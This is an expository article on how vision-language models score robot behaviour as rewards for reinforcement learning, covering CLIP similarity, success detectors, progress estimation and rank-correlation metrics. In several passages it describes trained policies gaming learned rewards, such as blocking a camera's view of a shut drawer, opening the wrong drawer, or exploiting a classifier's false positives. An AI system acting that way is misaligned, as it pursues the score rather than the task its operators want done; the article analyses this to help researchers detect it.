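# Rewards from vision-language models and how they are tied to environment dynamics and verified outcomes

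## What a reward has to do, and where a vision-language model fits

A vision-language model (VLM) is trained on images or video together with text, and can match the two or answer questions about a picture. Reinforcement learning trains an agent by trial and error. The agent acts, the result is scored with a number called the reward, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Since around 2022, researchers have used VLMs to produce the reward from camera images and a written instruction. Most of this work concerns robot arms, and some concerns agents that operate computers. Using a VLM means nobody has to write a reward program for each new task, but the agent can learn behaviour that scores well without completing the task.

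### The parts of the problem

A robot arm might be told to open the middle drawer of a three-drawer cabinet. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports results from a task of this kind in a physics simulator.

The *state* is everything that affects what happens next, including the angles of the arm's joints, the position of the gripper, and how far each drawer is open. An *action* is a command to the arm. The *environment dynamics* are the way the state changes in response to actions, usually written as a probability P(s′ | s, a) of reaching state s′ after taking action a in state s. For example, pulling slides a drawer out only if the gripper is holding the handle. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing actions from what it observes, which here is camera images and the arm's joint readings rather than the full state. An *episode*, or rollout, is one complete attempt. In the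 simulator of Luo and colleagues, an episode lasts 300 control steps, during which the policy makes 75 decisions of four arm actions each.

Each decision earns a reward r, which may be zero. The *return* of an episode is the discounted sum of its rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … = Σₜ γᵗrₜ

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes late rewards count for less. With γ = 0.999, the value in *CriticHack*, a reward of 1 at the last of 75 decisions is worth about 0.93 at the start of the episode, compared with about 0.02 if γ were 0.95. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return. In the textbook account of *11.3 Reinforcement Learning*, the agent starts with a list of possible states and actions but has to discover both the dynamics and the reward function by acting, so the reward is its only information about what the task is.

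The simplest reward for the drawer pays 1 if the middle drawer ends at least 54 mm open, the success threshold that Luo and colleagues use, and 0 otherwise. This is a *sparse reward*, one that arrives only when the task, or a step of it, is complete. It is hard to misinterpret but gives the robot very little help, because a robot that never happens to open the drawer gets 0 for every attempt, however close it came. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in their survey of the field, *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, that a signal at the end of the episode cannot show whether a given action advanced the task, changed nothing or undid earlier progress.

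A *dense reward* arrives at every moment or nearly so. Luo and colleagues built one from the drawer's opening d in millimetres. They define completion as Φ(d) = d/54, limited to between 0 and 1, and set the reward at each decision to the change in Φ. Pulling the drawer from 10 mm to 37 mm gives a reward of 0.5, and pushing it back gives −0.5. Over an episode, the intermediate terms cancel, so the rewards add up to final completion minus initial completion (discounting changes this slightly). The robot therefore gains nothing by repeatedly opening and shutting the drawer, which a reward for outward movement alone would encourage.

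### Writing the reward by hand

Even this dense reward pays nothing until the drawer moves, so it does not guide the gripper to the handle. Engineers add terms for that. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Text2Reward*, print the expert-written reward for a close relative of the task, "Open Cabinet Drawer" in the simulated benchmark ManiSkill2. Its main terms are:

- a penalty of twice the distance between the gripper's fingers and the surface of the handle;
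- a penalty for the angle between the gripper and the nearest of several stored grasping poses;
- once the fingers are within a centimetre of the handle and the gripper is in position around it, a bonus of 0.5, up to 0.5 more for how far the drawer has come towards its target, and up to 1.5 for the speed at which it is opening;
- once the drawer reaches its target, a further 3.5, a penalty for movement, and 1 more when the drawer is almost still.

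The 3.5 includes 1.5 that only makes up for the speed reward, which stops when the drawer reaches its target. Someone had to notice that gap, fill it, and choose all the other numbers. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) cites a survey in which 92% of reinforcement-learning researchers and practitioners reported designing rewards by manual trial and error, and 89% called the results sub-optimal.

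Besides the labour involved, another difficulty is that each term reads a variable inside the simulator, such as the points on the handle's surface or the position and velocity of the drawer's joint, and a camera image contains none of these as numbers. The variable for the handle also already refers to the correct drawer, so the program never has to work out what "middle" means. If the robot pulls the upper drawer instead, the target joint doesn't move and the terms for opening add no reward.

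On a physical robot, somebody has to supply those variables. *The Ingredients of Real-World Robotic Reinforcement Learning* (2020) likewise says that programming a reward can be simple in simulation, where the true state is available, but is much harder in a room without special instruments. *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (Singh, Yang and colleagues, 2019) lists sensors that earlier projects resorted to, including thermal cameras to follow liquids, motion capture to follow objects, and accelerometers to tell the state of a door. Each new task may need its own sensor setup.

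### Reward programs written by language models

Language models can write the reward code instead of human experts. Xie and colleagues gave GPT-4 an instruction and a description of the environment as Python classes, then trained policies on the reward code it returned. On 13 of 17 manipulation tasks, these policies matched or beat policies trained on expert-written code. Ma and colleagues added a search. GPT-4 reads the environment's source code and writes 16 candidate rewards, a policy is trained on each one, and the best candidate is added to the prompt with a summary of how its terms behaved during training. After five rounds, the rewards outperformed human-written ones on 83% of 29 tasks.

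Such programs can still contain ordinary mistakes. One of GPT-4's attempts at the drawer task, written without a worked example, gives a bonus of 1.0 at every step in which the drawer is motionless, whether open or shut, so a robot that never touches the cabinet also receives it.

Both methods also leave the problem of access unsolved. Xie and colleagues explain that this kind of reward code works on variables and does no perception, and Ma and colleagues require only that an environment's code expose the state and action variables. When Xie and colleagues moved two of their policies to a real arm, they had to estimate the objects' positions with an image-segmentation model and a depth camera.

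*Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) is a partial exception. They showed GPT-4 images of the starting scene and the goal, and had it write programs that find objects by colour and shape directly in the camera image. They kept a program only if it reported success on two expert episodes and rarely did so on 100 random ones. These programs don't need simulator variables, but similar colours, shadows and overlapping objects all caused trouble. Three identical drawer fronts would probably be difficult for such a program, because it would have to tell them apart by position alone while an arm moves in front of them.

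### Two kinds of vision-language model

A VLM can score the images directly, without the program. Two kinds of model can do this, and they produce the score in quite different ways.

The first kind embeds images and text in one space. CLIP is the standard example, and *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning* (Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues, 2023) describes how it works. One network, the image encoder, turns a picture into a vector, which is a long list of numbers, and another, the text encoder, turns a sentence into a vector of the same length. Training on pairs of images and captions pushes the vectors of matching pairs together and those of mismatched pairs apart. The reward is the similarity between the vectors of the current camera image and the instruction. The instruction needs encoding only once, so scoring each new image takes one pass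 through the image encoder.

Generative VLMs, such as the early model Flamingo, take images and text as input and produce text. One can ask such a model a question directly, such as "Is the middle drawer open?", and turn the answer into a reward. The answer may be a yes or no, a number, or a choice between two images, and the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers can be more useful than the answer itself. For example, RoboReward-8B grades a robot's attempt from 1 to 5. Luo and colleagues average the five grades, weighting each by the probability the model assigns to it, and rescale the average to lie between 0 and 1. This reward can reflect a small improvement that would not change the most likely grade.

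Generative models are more flexible but much slower. Venuto and colleagues turned to code partly because querying a large VLM often enough to supply rewards would slow training badly, and Zhang and colleagues still count latency among the main obstacles to using such models at every control step. Both kinds of model also handle some words in an instruction better than others. Luo and colleagues chose tasks that depend on spatial reference and object colour, both documented weaknesses of VLMs. The drawer instruction depends on a spatial word, "middle".

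### From camera image to policy update

In the main experiments of Luo and colleagues, one round of training goes like this:

1. The policy attempts the task. At each of the 75 decisions it takes in two camera views and the arm's joint readings and puts out the next four actions.
2. A separate camera films the attempt. Eight frames, spread evenly from the first step to the last, go to the reward model together with the instruction.
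3. The reward model returns one score between 0 and 1. That score becomes the reward for the 75th decision, and the other 74 decisions receive zero.
4. After 126 episodes the training algorithm updates the policy. A second network, the value network, has learned to predict the return from the situation at each decision. Decisions that turned out better than predicted become more likely, and those that turned out worse become less likely. The algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far one update can move the policy.
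5. The updated policy makes 126 fresh attempts, and so on for 40 rounds, or 5,040 episodes in all.

By contrast, the agent in Rocamonde and colleagues' setup stores its observations in a replay buffer, a memory of past steps, and CLIP scores a batch of the stored images at regular intervals. Each image gets its own reward, so the signal is dense.

In both arrangements the VLM's weights stay fixed, and it passes only a number to the policy. The update contains no information about why an episode scored well, so it makes the actions that raised the score more likely, whether the arm opened the middle drawer or blocked the camera's view of a shut drawer.

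### Dynamics and outcomes

To be fit to train on, a score must therefore track the changes the agent's actions make in the world and agree with verified outcomes.

A score is *grounded in the environment dynamics* to the extent that it changes when actions change the part of the state that matters to the task, and not otherwise. In the drawer task, the score should rise as the middle drawer opens, fall as it closes, and not change just because an arm waves, a shadow passes or time goes by. The hand-written reward Φ has this property because it is a function of the drawer's opening, but a VLM's score isn't guaranteed to have it. Zhang and colleagues warn that a reward curve can be smooth and plausible over time and still be wrong, because the model is responding to general motion or to how late in the video a frame comes, rather than to the instruction. A single image may also be insufficient,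 because a drawer that is 30 mm open looks much the same whether it is opening or closing. Some methods therefore compare images from before and after an action, and others score the futures that a learned simulator predicts.

A *verified outcome* is success or failure established independently of the reward model, by simulator state, a program check, a sensor or a person. Luo and colleagues determine success from the simulator's record of joints and contacts, which the reward model never receives. In *LIBERO* (2023), a benchmark of simulated household tasks, the goal of a drawer task includes the condition that a named drawer be "Open". According to *From Reasoning to Action* (2026), the benchmark checks such conditions against the simulator state after every control step. Rocamonde and colleagues had no such check for poses like kneeling, so a person watched the episodes and labelled them.

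In a simulator, there is often no need to train on a VLM's score because the verified outcome is available, and Luo and colleagues train on the true completion signal as their control. On a physical robot, verification requires a dedicated sensor or a person's attention. Singh and colleagues note that a typical training run passes through tens or even hundreds of thousands of states, far too many to label by hand. It is still practical to verify a sample of episodes, which is enough to test a reward model.

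Such a test can turn up two kinds of error. A *false positive* is a high score for behaviour that did not accomplish the task, and a *false negative* is a low score for behaviour that did. On the drawer, with some threshold separating high scores from low:

| What happened | Verified outcome | High score | Low score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The middle drawer ends 60 mm open | Success | Correct | False negative |
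| The gripper rests on the handle, all drawers shut | Failure | False positive | Correct |
| The upper drawer opens, the middle one stays shut | Failure (wrong object) | False positive | Correct |

The last row is a *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot performs the requested action on an object other than the one named. An image-based judge can easily overlook this mistake because nearly everything in the picture is correct.

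A false negative withholds reward from a success, which slows learning and can stall it if successes are rare. A false positive rewards a failure. Training steers the policy towards whatever scores well, so, as Singh and colleagues argue, the policy exploits a learned success classifier through its false positives. These errors can be rare in the first episodes and become common later.

A score can also do well on one question and badly on the other. For example, a score that tracked the upper drawer to the millimetre would follow the robot's actions closely but reward the wrong task. Another score might judge every finished episode correctly but be no use for telling a good pull from a bad one halfway through. A better policy doesn't prove that the reward was sound, either. When Luo and colleagues trained against a learned score, the robot opened both the right drawer and the wrong one more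 often.

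## Scoring images by their similarity to an instruction

The simplest way to get a reward from a VLM is to embed the camera image and the instruction with CLIP and use the similarity of the two embeddings as the reward. Most of the experiments that established this method date from 2022 and 2023. More recent papers usually use it as a baseline or as a small addition to another reward.

### The cosine reward

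The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, e_l for the instruction and e_o for the camera image, each 512 numbers long in one of the smaller CLIP models:

R = (e_l · e_o) / (‖e_l‖ ‖e_o‖)

Rocamonde and colleagues first tried this on two standard control problems, CartPole (balancing a pole on a moving cart) and MountainCar (driving a car up a hill). CartPole episodes normally end when the pole falls. The researchers removed that rule because, with it, any positive reward would teach the agent to balance the pole, since longer episodes would accumulate more reward. Agents trained on CLIP's score then solved CartPole every time. They failed on MountainCar with its usual graphics, a bare line and a schematic car, but solved it once the researchers redrew it with realistic textures.

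### Removing what the baseline already describes

Every image from a humanoid simulator shows a humanoid robot, so part of its similarity to "a humanoid robot kneeling" has nothing to do with kneeling. Rocamonde and colleagues' *goal-baseline regularisation* reduces the influence of that part. The user supplies a second sentence describing the scene without the goal, here "a humanoid robot". Let g, b and s be the vectors for the goal sentence, the baseline sentence and the image, each scaled to length 1, and let L be the line through b and g. The reward is

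R = 1 − ½ ‖α proj_L(s) + (1 − α)s − g‖²

where proj_L(s) is the point on L nearest to s, and α, between 0 and 1, sets the strength. At α = 0 this is the plain cosine, because ‖s − g‖² = 2 − 2 s·g for vectors of length 1. At α = 1 only the image's position along the line from baseline to goal matters.

To illustrate the effect, suppose there are only two dimensions. The first measures how much something looks like a robot, and the second measures how much it kneels. If g = (0.8, 0.6) and b = (0.8, −0.6), the line L is vertical, and projecting an image onto it replaces the image's first coordinate with 0.8 and leaves the second unchanged.

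| Image | s | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kneeling robot, oddly rendered | (0.28, 0.96) | 0.800 | 0.901 | 0.935 |
| Standing robot | (1, 0) | 0.800 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Kneeling shape that looks nothing like a robot | (−0.8, 0.6) | −0.280 | 0.680 | 1.000 |

The plain cosine gives the kneeling and standing robots the same reward. Full projection moves the kneeling robot to (0.8, 0.96), which is 0.36 from the goal. It then scores 1 − 0.36²/2 = 0.935, while the standing robot scores 0.820. The risk, shown in the last row, is that full projection also discards the evidence that the object isn't a robot and gives it a perfect score. Rocamonde and colleagues left α adjustable because the line might not capture everything relevant, and found that most intermediate values worked better than either extreme.

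### The humanoid experiments

Their main experiments used a simulated humanoid with no hand-written reward. The reward was the cosine similarity without regularisation. Each task had a one-sentence prompt, the first one they tried, and training ran for 10 million steps in episodes of 100 steps.

| Task | Prompt | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Kneeling | "a humanoid robot kneeling" | 100% |
| Lotus position | "a humanoid robot seated down, meditating in the lotus position" | 100% |
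| Standing up | "a humanoid robot standing up" | 100% |
| Arms raised | "a humanoid robot standing up, with both arms raised" | 100% |
| Splits | "a humanoid robot practicing gymnastics, doing the side splits" | 100% |
| Hands on hips | "a humanoid robot standing up with hands on hips" | 64% |
| Arms crossed | "a humanoid robot standing up, with its arms crossed" | 0% |
| Standing on one leg | "a humanoid robot standing up on one leg" | 0% |

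One of the researchers watched 100 episodes per task and labelled how much of each episode met a written criterion. For example, kneeling required both knees on the floor, and hands that merely touched did not count as crossed arms. An episode counted as a success if the robot met the criterion for at least half of the steps. For each task, the researchers evaluated the saved policy with the highest CLIP reward from four training runs, so the table shows results from the best-scoring run, not a typical one.

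The simulated robot's round feet may make standing on one leg impossible. For the two arm poses, Rocamonde and colleagues suspect that the problem is CLIP, since a robot with its hands on its hips looks much like one that is just standing. On all three tasks, regularisation at a strength of 0.2 made little difference, and higher strengths made the results worse.

Rendering greatly affected success on the kneeling task, which was 36% with the simulator's original colours and camera. More realistic colours raised this to 91%, and a fixed camera with a better view of the robot brought it to 100%. Rocamonde and colleagues think CLIP's scores are more reliable for scenes that resemble its training images.

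The size of the CLIP model mattered even more. Of the four models used to train kneeling policies, only the largest worked, with 100% success against 0% for each of the others. The models were also compared without training a policy, using images that a person had labelled as kneeling or not. The measure was EPIC distance, which in this setting is √((1 − ρ)/2), where ρ is the correlation between the CLIP score and the human label. The distance fell smoothly as model size increased, so it ranked the models correctly but did not show at what size success would jump from 0% to 100%.

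### Scoring the goal against alternatives

Baumli, Baveja and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, turned the similarity into a yes-or-no reward. They compared each image with the goal sentence and with a fixed set of negative prompts, sentences describing other tasks in the same environment. A softmax converts the similarities into probabilities that add up to 1:

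p(goal) = exp(c_goal/τ) / Σᵢ exp(cᵢ/τ)

Each c is a cosine similarity, the sum runs over the goal and the negatives, and the temperature τ controls how sharply the softmax separates them. The reward is 1 if p(goal) exceeds a threshold β and 0 otherwise.

The softmax magnifies small differences. With τ = 0.01 and two negatives whose similarities are 0.25 and 0.24, a goal similarity of 0.27 gives a probability of about 0.84, and 0.30 gives 0.99. A threshold of 0.95 would separate these two cases, although their cosines differ by only 0.03. But the result depends on which alternatives are in the list. For the drawer task, the negatives should include "the upper drawer is open", and the model would still have to distinguish it from the goal.

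Baumli and colleagues tested this in two domains. In Playhouse, a simulated home, the agent had to find an object, lift it, or put it near another object. In AndroidEnv, an emulated phone, it opened apps by touching the screen, first from a set of ten common apps and then from a set with fifty more. The agent started from a random policy and trained only on the VLM's reward, while the researchers recorded the true reward for evaluation. The two rewards rose together, with a steady gap between them because the VLM's reward was not perfectly accurate. The true reward did not fall as the VLM's kept rising, but Baumli and colleagues limit that finding to their training budget, so it may not hold for longer training. An episode ended as soon as the VLM's reward reached 1, so a false positive stopped the agent before it could finish the task.

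Here too, increasing model size from 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters made the reward more accurate on recorded Playhouse episodes, and agents trained with the larger models earned more true reward. Prompt wording also mattered on the phone, where "Screenshot of [TASK] on Android" worked better than "Open [TASK]", probably because image captions tend to describe what is visible and rarely give commands.

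### Scoring video

Other projects embedded several frames at once. *MineDojo* (Fan, Wang and colleagues, 2022) trained MineCLIP on 640,000 short clips of people playing Minecraft, paired with what the players were saying. MineCLIP scores the agent's latest 16 frames against the instruction. On eight tasks where the game could check success, *MineDojo* combined this score with a reward for verified success. The resulting agents did about as well overall as agents trained with hand-written dense rewards, though results on individual tasks differed widely. The MineCLIP agents succeeded 84% of the time at hunting a cow and 12% at shearing a sheep, compared with 48% and 52% for the agents with hand-written rewards. With ordinary CLIP in place of MineCLIP, success was 0% on all eight tasks.

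For stationary goals, such as a portal, rewarding a high score at every step could teach the agent to stare at the object without moving closer. Fan and colleagues fixed this by rewarding the change in score from one step to the next. The same method prevents a robot from accumulating reward by repeatedly opening and shutting a drawer.

RoboCLIP, by Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues (2023), scores a video of the whole episode. A video model trained on clips of people doing everyday tasks compares 32 frames with a sentence or one demonstration video, and the similarity becomes a single reward at the end of the episode. Policies trained with sentences such as "robot closing green drawer" completed three simulated tasks before any training on the true reward. On harder tasks, the robot sometimes reached the object but didn't finish. The researchers picked the best policy from each run by its true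 reward, which would be unavailable on most physical robots. *RARM* (2026), a paper on progress rewards, uses RoboCLIP as a baseline alongside newer models that estimate progress directly.

### Where similarity breaks down

A task usually involves changing something, but a single image shows only where things are at one moment. Sontakke and colleagues tested whether this matters by replacing their video model with ordinary CLIP, applied to the last frame of the episode. The resulting reward gave no useful signal, which they attribute to CLIP's lack of information about motion and task completion.

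*ViSTa Dataset* (Wybitul, Gunter and colleagues, 2024) measured the weakness without training any policies, by testing how well models matched more than 4,000 videos to descriptions. CLIP, scoring the average of 32 frame embeddings, was good at recognising objects, worse at properties such as whether a drawer was open, and poor at judging whether someone had carried out a particular action. When the candidate descriptions contained the same actions in different orders, it did barely better than always guessing the most common answer, as expected, since averaging discards the order of the frames. But ViCLIP, a smaller model built for video, did no better, so giving a model several frames doesn't guarantee that it will recognise the order of events.

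Spatial words such as "middle" are another weak point, because cosine similarity gives no extra weight to the word, or the small part of the image, that identifies the correct drawer.

The score also changes very little as a task advances. According to *ReCAST* (2026), a paper on image generation, CLIP places images and sentences in separate regions of the embedding space, so their cosines fall in a narrow positive band. Suppose the score is 0.25 with the drawer shut and 0.27 with it open. A shadow or an arm movement that shifts the score by 0.02 then counts as much as opening the drawer. The constant 0.25 does no harm if all episodes have the same length, but if success ends the episode, an agent that finishes halfway through gives up about half the reward it could have collected.

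Even in a recent version of the method, the score often fails to rise as the robot makes progress. *Reward-Zero* (Zhang, Alchaer and colleagues, 2026) penalises similarity to the starting image and phrases goals as end states, such as "The cabinet drawer is fully open". In a test on frames from known stages of successful robot episodes, the score rose from one stage to the next 72% of the time. The paper uses the score to supplement hand-written dense rewards.

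### MARVL's diagnosis and repair

In *MARVL*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined these problems on Meta-World, a benchmark of simulated robot-arm tasks. They embedded images from five tasks, each filmed from three viewpoints, and found that the embeddings clustered by camera position rather than by task. When they scored a successful button press from start to finish, the reward fluctuated and often fell as the arm neared the button. They also compared every task's images with every task's instruction, and the correct pairs were barely distinguishable from the rest.

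Zhou and colleagues' repair has three parts. To reduce the effect of the camera, they fine-tune CLIP on 500 images of scenes rendered from several viewpoints. One encoder produces a code for the scene and another produces a code for the viewpoint. A decoder must rebuild an image from the scene code of one picture and the viewpoint code of another, which discourages camera information in the scene code. The reward uses only the scene encoder. When they switched cameras every five steps during a successful episode, the original reward fluctuated, while the repaired one stayed consistent.

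The method extends the idea behind goal-baseline regularisation. It splits each task into stages, with a sentence and a goal image for each, and takes the direction from the embedding of the stage's starting image to that of its goal image. It keeps an image's movement along that direction and multiplies everything else by 1 − α. With α set to 0.8, the rest shrinks to a fifth of its size, so the ratio of signal to noise, measured as squared length, improves 25-fold. This helps only if movement along the direction tracks progress, which is why the stages are short. The method does the same for text, using the direction from "robot arm" to the stage's instruction.

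Lastly, they suppress low scores, which an agent could otherwise collect without making progress. They record the scores from the first 10,000 steps, set a threshold θ at the 97th percentile, and pass each later score c through a steep S-shaped function:

r = 1 / (1 + exp(−100(c − θ)))

A score 0.05 above the threshold becomes a reward of 0.993, and one 0.05 below it becomes 0.007.

On eight Meta-World tasks, with five training runs each, agents trained with MARVL learned faster and reached higher success rates than those trained with earlier VLM rewards, including LIV and FuRL, which adapt the embeddings for use as rewards. MARVL matched Meta-World's hand-written dense reward on tasks such as pressing a button and closing a window, and beat it on pushing an object and opening a door. Removing the projection or the stages slowed learning but left final success about the same. Without the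 threshold, performance on the button task collapsed during training. The fine-tuned model also worked on Panda-Gym, a simulator with a different robot and visual style, where the version without fine-tuning did much worse.

In these experiments, however, Zhou and colleagues multiplied MARVL's VLM reward by 0.05 and added it to a true reward of 1 for completing the task, so the VLM reward did not have to define success on its own. The policy also read the simulator's state directly, so only the reward depended on images. The gains therefore show that a repaired similarity score can help an agent find a verified success sooner.

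## Asking an untrained judge: success questions, progress numbers and comparisons

Asking a generative VLM a question avoids the narrow band of cosine similarities, but the result depends heavily on the question and on how the answer becomes a number. The methods in this section prompt a VLM to judge whether the task succeeded, how far along it is, or which of several images is closest to the goal. All but one use models that were not trained for this job.

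### Did the robot succeed?

The exception is the paper that introduced the yes-or-no format, *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors* (Du, Konyushkova and colleagues, 2023). It treated success detection as question answering about video. The model receives eight frames covering about seven seconds and a question such as "Did the robot successfully insert the large gear?" A yes becomes a reward of 1 and a no becomes 0.

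Du and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter version of Flamingo on clips in which people had marked the moment of success. On videos of people doing everyday tasks, the original Flamingo had a balanced accuracy of 50%, no better than guessing. Putting four examples in the prompt raised this to 52%, and fine-tuning raised it to 62%.

The fine-tuned model did much better on a real robot arm that inserted and removed gears. It judged 94–96% of insertions and 82–87% of removals correctly, compared with at least 97% for detectors that the robotics team had built for each task. When Du and colleagues switched to a camera behind the basket, the specialised detectors' accuracy fell by 11 to 49 percentage points, while the VLM's fell by less than 8. They also used the model to select demonstrations for a policy to copy, and the resulting policies succeeded in 55–75% of trials. They still wanted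 a thorough study of false positives and false negatives before anyone used such a detector as a reward.

Ma, Hejna and colleagues (2024, *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners*) later asked an untrained model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, the same kind of question about videos of a simulated two-armed robot. Gemini recognised 73% of the successes, but only a third of the episodes it labelled as successes were successful. That share rose to 44% when the model reasoned in words first. Policies that copied the selected episodes often did worse than policies that copied every episode, probably because so many of the selected episodes were failures.

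Newer models may well be better at this question. *D&A* (2026), a paper on prompting for progress, reports that frontier models given a simple prompt asking how far a task has advanced tend to act as success detectors, and their answers barely distinguish one partial attempt from another. A yes-or-no reward has the same drawback even when it is always right.

### Completion percentages from shuffled frames

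To get a dense signal, Ma and colleagues developed Generative Value Learning (GVL). The prompt contains the instruction, the first frame of the video (labelled as the start) and 30 frames from the whole episode in random order. The VLM outputs a completion percentage from 0 to 100 for each frame. Putting the percentages back in chronological order gives a progress curve.

The shuffling is necessary because a VLM that sees the frames in order tends to produce steadily rising numbers whatever happens in the video. Ma and colleagues suspect that training on ordinary videos teaches models to rely on chronology. When the frames are shuffled, a frame's position in the prompt contains no information about progress, so the model has to judge progress from the images. The first frame stays in place to mark the starting point, because a video of a drawer opening looks like a video of a drawer closing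 when played backwards.

The model also needs to receive the frames together. On robot demonstrations from the RT-1 dataset, scores for one frame at a time had almost no relation to the order of events, while GVL's scores followed that order fairly closely. Each percentage the model writes stays in its context, which helps it keep later percentages consistent with earlier ones. However, the standard procedure needs a finished episode, so it suits grading recorded data better than giving feedback during an attempt.

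### Value-order correlation

Ma and colleagues measured the quality of these curves with *value-order correlation* (VOC), the rank correlation between the predicted values and the true order of the frames. It runs from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one. With n frames and no ties, the usual formula is

VOC = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a frame's rank by predicted value and its rank in time. Suppose a model assigns 0, 20, 10, 60 and 100% to five successive frames of a drawer opening. Two neighbouring frames are in the wrong order, so Σd² = 2 and VOC = 1 − 12/120 = 0.9.

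Because VOC needs no progress labels, Ma and colleagues could test GVL on 1,000 videos from 50 robot datasets. GVL's average VOC was 0.74 on RT-1 and 0.51 on Bridge, two sets of demonstrations. On a harder collection of 250 household tasks for a two-armed robot, such as folding a dress or removing gears from a board, the median was only 0.12. Adding one solved example to the prompt raised it to 0.37. Videos of people doing the same tasks also worked as examples.

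However, a high VOC is weaker evidence than it looks. In the example above, percentages of 0, 2, 1, 3 and 4 would also score 0.9, even though the fully open drawer gets only 4%. A model that reported only elapsed time would score 1.0 on every video, so the measure cannot rule out the reliance on elapsed time that Zhang and colleagues warn about. The measure also makes little sense for wiping or stirring, where frames from different moments look alike and have no single correct order.

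A low VOC is ambiguous too, because it can reflect either a failed attempt or a poor view of the scene. The average was −0.01 on DROID, a large set of household demonstrations, and many of the low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or an arm blocking the view. Ma and colleagues used VOC to detect success, accepting only episodes that scored above 0.5. On the simulated two-armed tasks, 71% of the accepted episodes were real successes, or 85% when the prompt included an example.

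They also used GVL to train policies on real demonstrations, giving more weight to actions that were followed by a rise in the predicted percentage. In ten trials per task, successes rose from 6.5 to 9 for closing a laptop but fell from 6 to 4 for opening a drawer. The average VOC was 0.59 for the laptop and 0.09 for the drawer, whose movement was hard to see from the overhead camera. Here the low VOC was a useful sign that the drawer scores were too noisy to train on.

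The method needs a strong model. *OpenGVL* (Budzianowski, Wiśnios and colleagues, 2025) repeated it with ten open models and three proprietary ones. On videos of door opening, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.92 without examples, the best open model scored 0.64, and models with 3 or 4 billion parameters scored close to zero. On two private datasets of electronics assembly, which requires sub-millimetre precision, models given no examples did no better than chance.

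Progress percentages are still a problem for failed attempts. *D&A* argues that many prompting methods find progress in failures, either because the prompt implies that the task succeeded or because the method only ranks frames against each other. It instead has the VLM describe what happens, write down what complete success would look like, and only then score the video against a rubric. The scale therefore doesn't depend on the video's own frames, and the last frame need not get the top score. The paper reports that the method matches or beats reward models trained for the purpose, and that its scores work as rewards for reinforcement learning.

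### The probability of "True"

Open models may do badly at GVL because of the answer format. A model could understand the video but lack the instruction-following and numerical skills needed to write a well-formed number for each of 30 shuffled frames. *TOPReward* (Chen, Harrison and colleagues, 2026) therefore avoids numbers. The model is shown the video up to time t, in normal order, followed by a statement that the robot completes the given task and the instruction "Decide whether the above statement is True or not."

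A language model produces its answer by assigning a probability to every possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. TOPReward reads the probability of the token "True" directly, and the model doesn't write anything:

r_t = log p("True" | frames 1 to t, instruction)

The table shows how this might work on the drawer. The probabilities are invented, and the four prefixes are the same video cut off at later and later points.

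| Video up to the moment when | p("True") | r_t | Normalised score |
|---|---|---|---|
| the arm is still at rest | 0.01 | −4.61 | 0 |
| the gripper holds the handle | 0.05 | −3.00 | 0.37 |
| the drawer is half open | 0.30 | −1.20 | 0.78 |
| the drawer is open | 0.80 | −0.22 | 1 |

Taking the logarithm makes early progress easier to see. Going from 1% to 5% raises the logarithm by 1.61, almost as much as going from 5% to 30%, although a yes-or-no answer would be "no" at all three values. For reinforcement learning, one could reward the increase in the logarithm from one prefix to the next, as with the hand-written Φ.

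The last column rescales each episode so that its lowest score is 0 and its highest is 1. Chen and colleagues use it to plot curves and measure progress. It is unsuitable as a live reward because the highest and lowest scores are known only at the end. It also makes failure look like success. If the drawer never opened and the probabilities were 0.01, 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03, the normalised scores would be 0, 0.63, 0.63 and 1. The raw final score would be −3.51, far below the −0.22 in the table.

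To test the method, Chen and colleagues built ManiRewardBench, a collection of 130 real manipulation tasks on four robot platforms. People marked where each subtask began and ended, and a separate set of episodes includes failures. The researchers also used 33 datasets from Open X-Embodiment, the public collection on which GVL was first tested. This comparison on Open X-Embodiment gives both methods the same underlying models:

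| Model | VOC with GVL | VOC with TOPReward |
|---|---|---|
| Molmo2-8B (open) | −0.02 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (open) | 0.22 | 0.87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (proprietary) | 0.57 | 0.43 |

On the successful episodes of ManiRewardBench, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 0.32 with GVL and 0.94 with TOPReward. The model's weights were the same in both cases, so it must have been able to follow the task much better than the percentages it wrote under GVL suggested.

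The order reverses on Gemini, with GVL also ahead on all four robot platforms in ManiRewardBench. Chen and colleagues suggest that formatting may be part of the reason. Gemini's interface wraps every prompt in a chat template, the markup that separates a user's message from the model's reply, whereas the open models received the bare text. Adding a chat template to Qwen3-VL-8B cut its average VOC on three of the platforms from 0.95 to 0.50, and Molmo2-8B's fell from 0.65 to 0.52. Because markup the user doesn't see can affect the reward this much, it needs retesting with every new model. The researchers chose the word "True" because its probability differed most between successful and failed episodes, so labelled outcomes partly shaped the prompt.

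TOPReward is given frames in order, and more of them each time, so a score that simply grew with the length of the video would also get a perfect VOC. Chen and colleagues checked for this by pairing 150 videos of successful episodes with the wrong instructions. The average final score was −1.68 with the right instruction and −5.04 with instructions from other tasks, or typical probabilities of about 19% and 0.6%, so the score does depend on the instruction. This is an easier test than a wrong-object failure, where everything but the object matches the instruction.

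They also tested success detection on 150 successes and 129 failures. Their score combines the rise in the model's preference for "True" over "False" with its answer to a direct yes-or-no question about the full video. They measured ROC-AUC, the chance that a random success scores higher than a random failure. The score reached 0.94 with Qwen3-VL-8B, compared with 0.73 for GVL on the same model and 0.93 for Robometer, a reward model trained on robot data.

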